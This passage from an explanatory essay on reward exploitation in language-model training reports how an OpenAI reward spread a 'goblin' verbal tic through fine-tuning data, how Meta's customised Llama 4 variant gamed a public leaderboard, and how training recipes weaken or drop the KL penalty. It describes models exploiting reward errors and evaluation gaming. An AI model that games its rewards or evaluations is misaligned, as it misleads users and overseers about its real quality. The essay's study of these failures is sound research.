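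OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher. Because the comparison was within tasks, the result can't be explained by some tasks producing both more goblins and higher rewards, but the reward may have favoured playful writing in general, with goblins as a side effect.

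Developers applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it didn't have them. An evaluation limited to the prompts where a reward applies would miss this kind of spread.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which outputs from reinforcement learning become training examples for later supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

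Such a loop would weaken a KL penalty's protection, because the reference policy itself would learn the habit. Suppose developers fine-tune a new reference policy on outputs that often mention goblins, then train it with a reward that does not depend on those mentions. The optimal KL-regularised policy would mention goblins as often as the reference policy does. Developers would therefore need to correct the fine-tuning data as well as the reward.

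OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions.

### Llama 4 and the public leaderboard

Users can also judge a model before they adopt it, by voting on Chatbot Arena (also called LMArena). When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, *The Llama 4 herd* (Meta, 2025) reported a score of 1417 on the site. That score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model people could download.

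LMArena responded in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear it had customised this version for human preference. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the customised version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

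The customised version ranked second, or fifth after adjustment for style features such as length and formatting. The released version ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder notes that score differences between models are often small, so the 30-place gap may not mean a large difference in how often users preferred each version.

Later that month, in the interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said the released model ranked 35th and asked Meta's chief executive about the gap. Zuckerberg replied that the team had found it relatively easy to tune a version that could rank near the top, but that the released model did not have this tuning. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks, as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell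 a researcher like me what to do*.

Meta hadn't tuned the released model for the leaderboard's voters, so its low rank doesn't show that preference training failed under a new judge. Zuckerberg offered more relevant evidence when he said that optimising too much for such leaderboards had "led us astray" and had not led to the best product, the most usage or the best feedback in Meta's own assistant. However, he gave no figures and had an obvious reason to play down a leaderboard on which the released model had done badly.

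*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena in the month before the Llama 4 release. Choosing the best-scoring of many variants inflates the score even without any training on votes. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high.

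Training on the site's data can have a much larger effect. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of that data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret this as overfitting to the leaderboard, but a model can score higher on ArenaHard without getting worse elsewhere. Some of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

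### The KL penalty in preference training

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that preference training typically includes a KL penalty because the policy may otherwise exploit the reward model's errors. Developers often apply the penalty to each token and the reward only at the end of the response.

In recent research, though, Lamparth, Ahmed, Liu and their colleagues all trained language models with weak penalties or none.

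Another way to limit exploitation is to spend less time training on rewards that a model can easily exploit. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages. After supervised fine-tuning, the team trained the model on reasoning and coding, where programs can check the results. They left preference training until last because its reward was the easiest to exploit. They used a language-model judge earlier, for instruction following, but saw no serious exploitation there. They suggest that the model already followed instructions well enough to leave little room for exploitation.

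The final training stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2 from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on two search benchmarks barely changed, and a third fell slightly, from 54.0% to 51.4%. The creative-writing win rate was still below the 60.3% of GLM-4.5-Air, which another developer trained from the same base model.

Putting preference training last resembles early stopping because both limit how long a policy can learn from a weak judge. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this order doesn't protect what the model learned earlier, because every stage changes the same parameters. They also say that some of their conclusions rest on experience rather than full comparison runs.

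### The KL penalty in training on checkable answers

Developers have more reason to drop the KL penalty when a program can check the answers. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty suits a reward model fitted to the reference policy's outputs, since that model may be unreliable on other outputs. A program that checks a final answer doesn't have this weakness, so the penalty may only restrict the policy. Removing it also saves the memory and computation used to run the reference model.

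*Gazal-R1* (2025), a training recipe for medical reasoning, sets β to zero for similar reasons. It adds that the policy moves far from the reference model with or without the penalty, which might equally mean the usual penalties are too weak. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, also sets β to zero.

These recipes still use clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. Clipping limits each step but not the total distance from the reference policy. Gazal-R1 sets the upper limit at 28%, and ten such increases in a row would make a token almost 12 times as likely.

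Experiments on the trained tasks mostly support dropping the KL penalty. *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* (2025) reports that a small video-reasoning model improved without it. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), the penalty had no noticeable effect on training. However, that comparison used success rates on the training set, so it couldn't show whether performance fell elsewhere.

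*APO* (2025) looked for such a loss in models that handle images and text. Models trained without the penalty learned faster and did better on reasoning tasks, but those trained with it did consistently better on general benchmarks, which the paper attributes to less forgetting. A program that checks answers is a narrow judge because it can mark every answer correctly without measuring other abilities that users care about. As a compromise, the paper proposes weakening the penalty on good answers to difficult questions.

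*Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses a KL penalty in long reasoning runs to prevent instability and a loss of variety in the model's outputs, but periodically resets the reference policy to a recent copy of the model. This allows training to continue, but after each reset the penalty no longer counts earlier drift. If a response becomes ten times as likely in each of five periods, it ends up 100,000 times as likely as at the start, while the penalty never reflects more than a tenfold change.

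Most of these recipes come from research projects, many with small models, so they are weak evidence about the settings in the most widely used systems. Their results also don't justify dropping the KL penalty in preference training.

### Missing comparison runs

OpenAI's posts on GPT-4o and the goblins give no β, no reward weights and no reward model that outsiders could test. Meta's announcement says that supervised fine-tuning and DPO can constrain a model too much and hinder later reinforcement learning, so the company used both lightly. The announcement also gives no β and no results for the customised Maverick in Meta's own products.

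These cases show that judge mismatch reaches users, but not whether a different penalty or objective would have prevented it. To find out for GPT-4o, OpenAI would have to train versions of the April update with and without the click reward, at different values of β, and with alternatives such as a χ² penalty. It would then have to test them on people's later judgements as well as their immediate clicks.

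The public cases also can't show how common the problem is, because they involve faults that were easy to see. Users noticed the flattery and the goblins in ordinary conversations, but they would find it much harder to notice that a model had become slightly less accurate and more confident.
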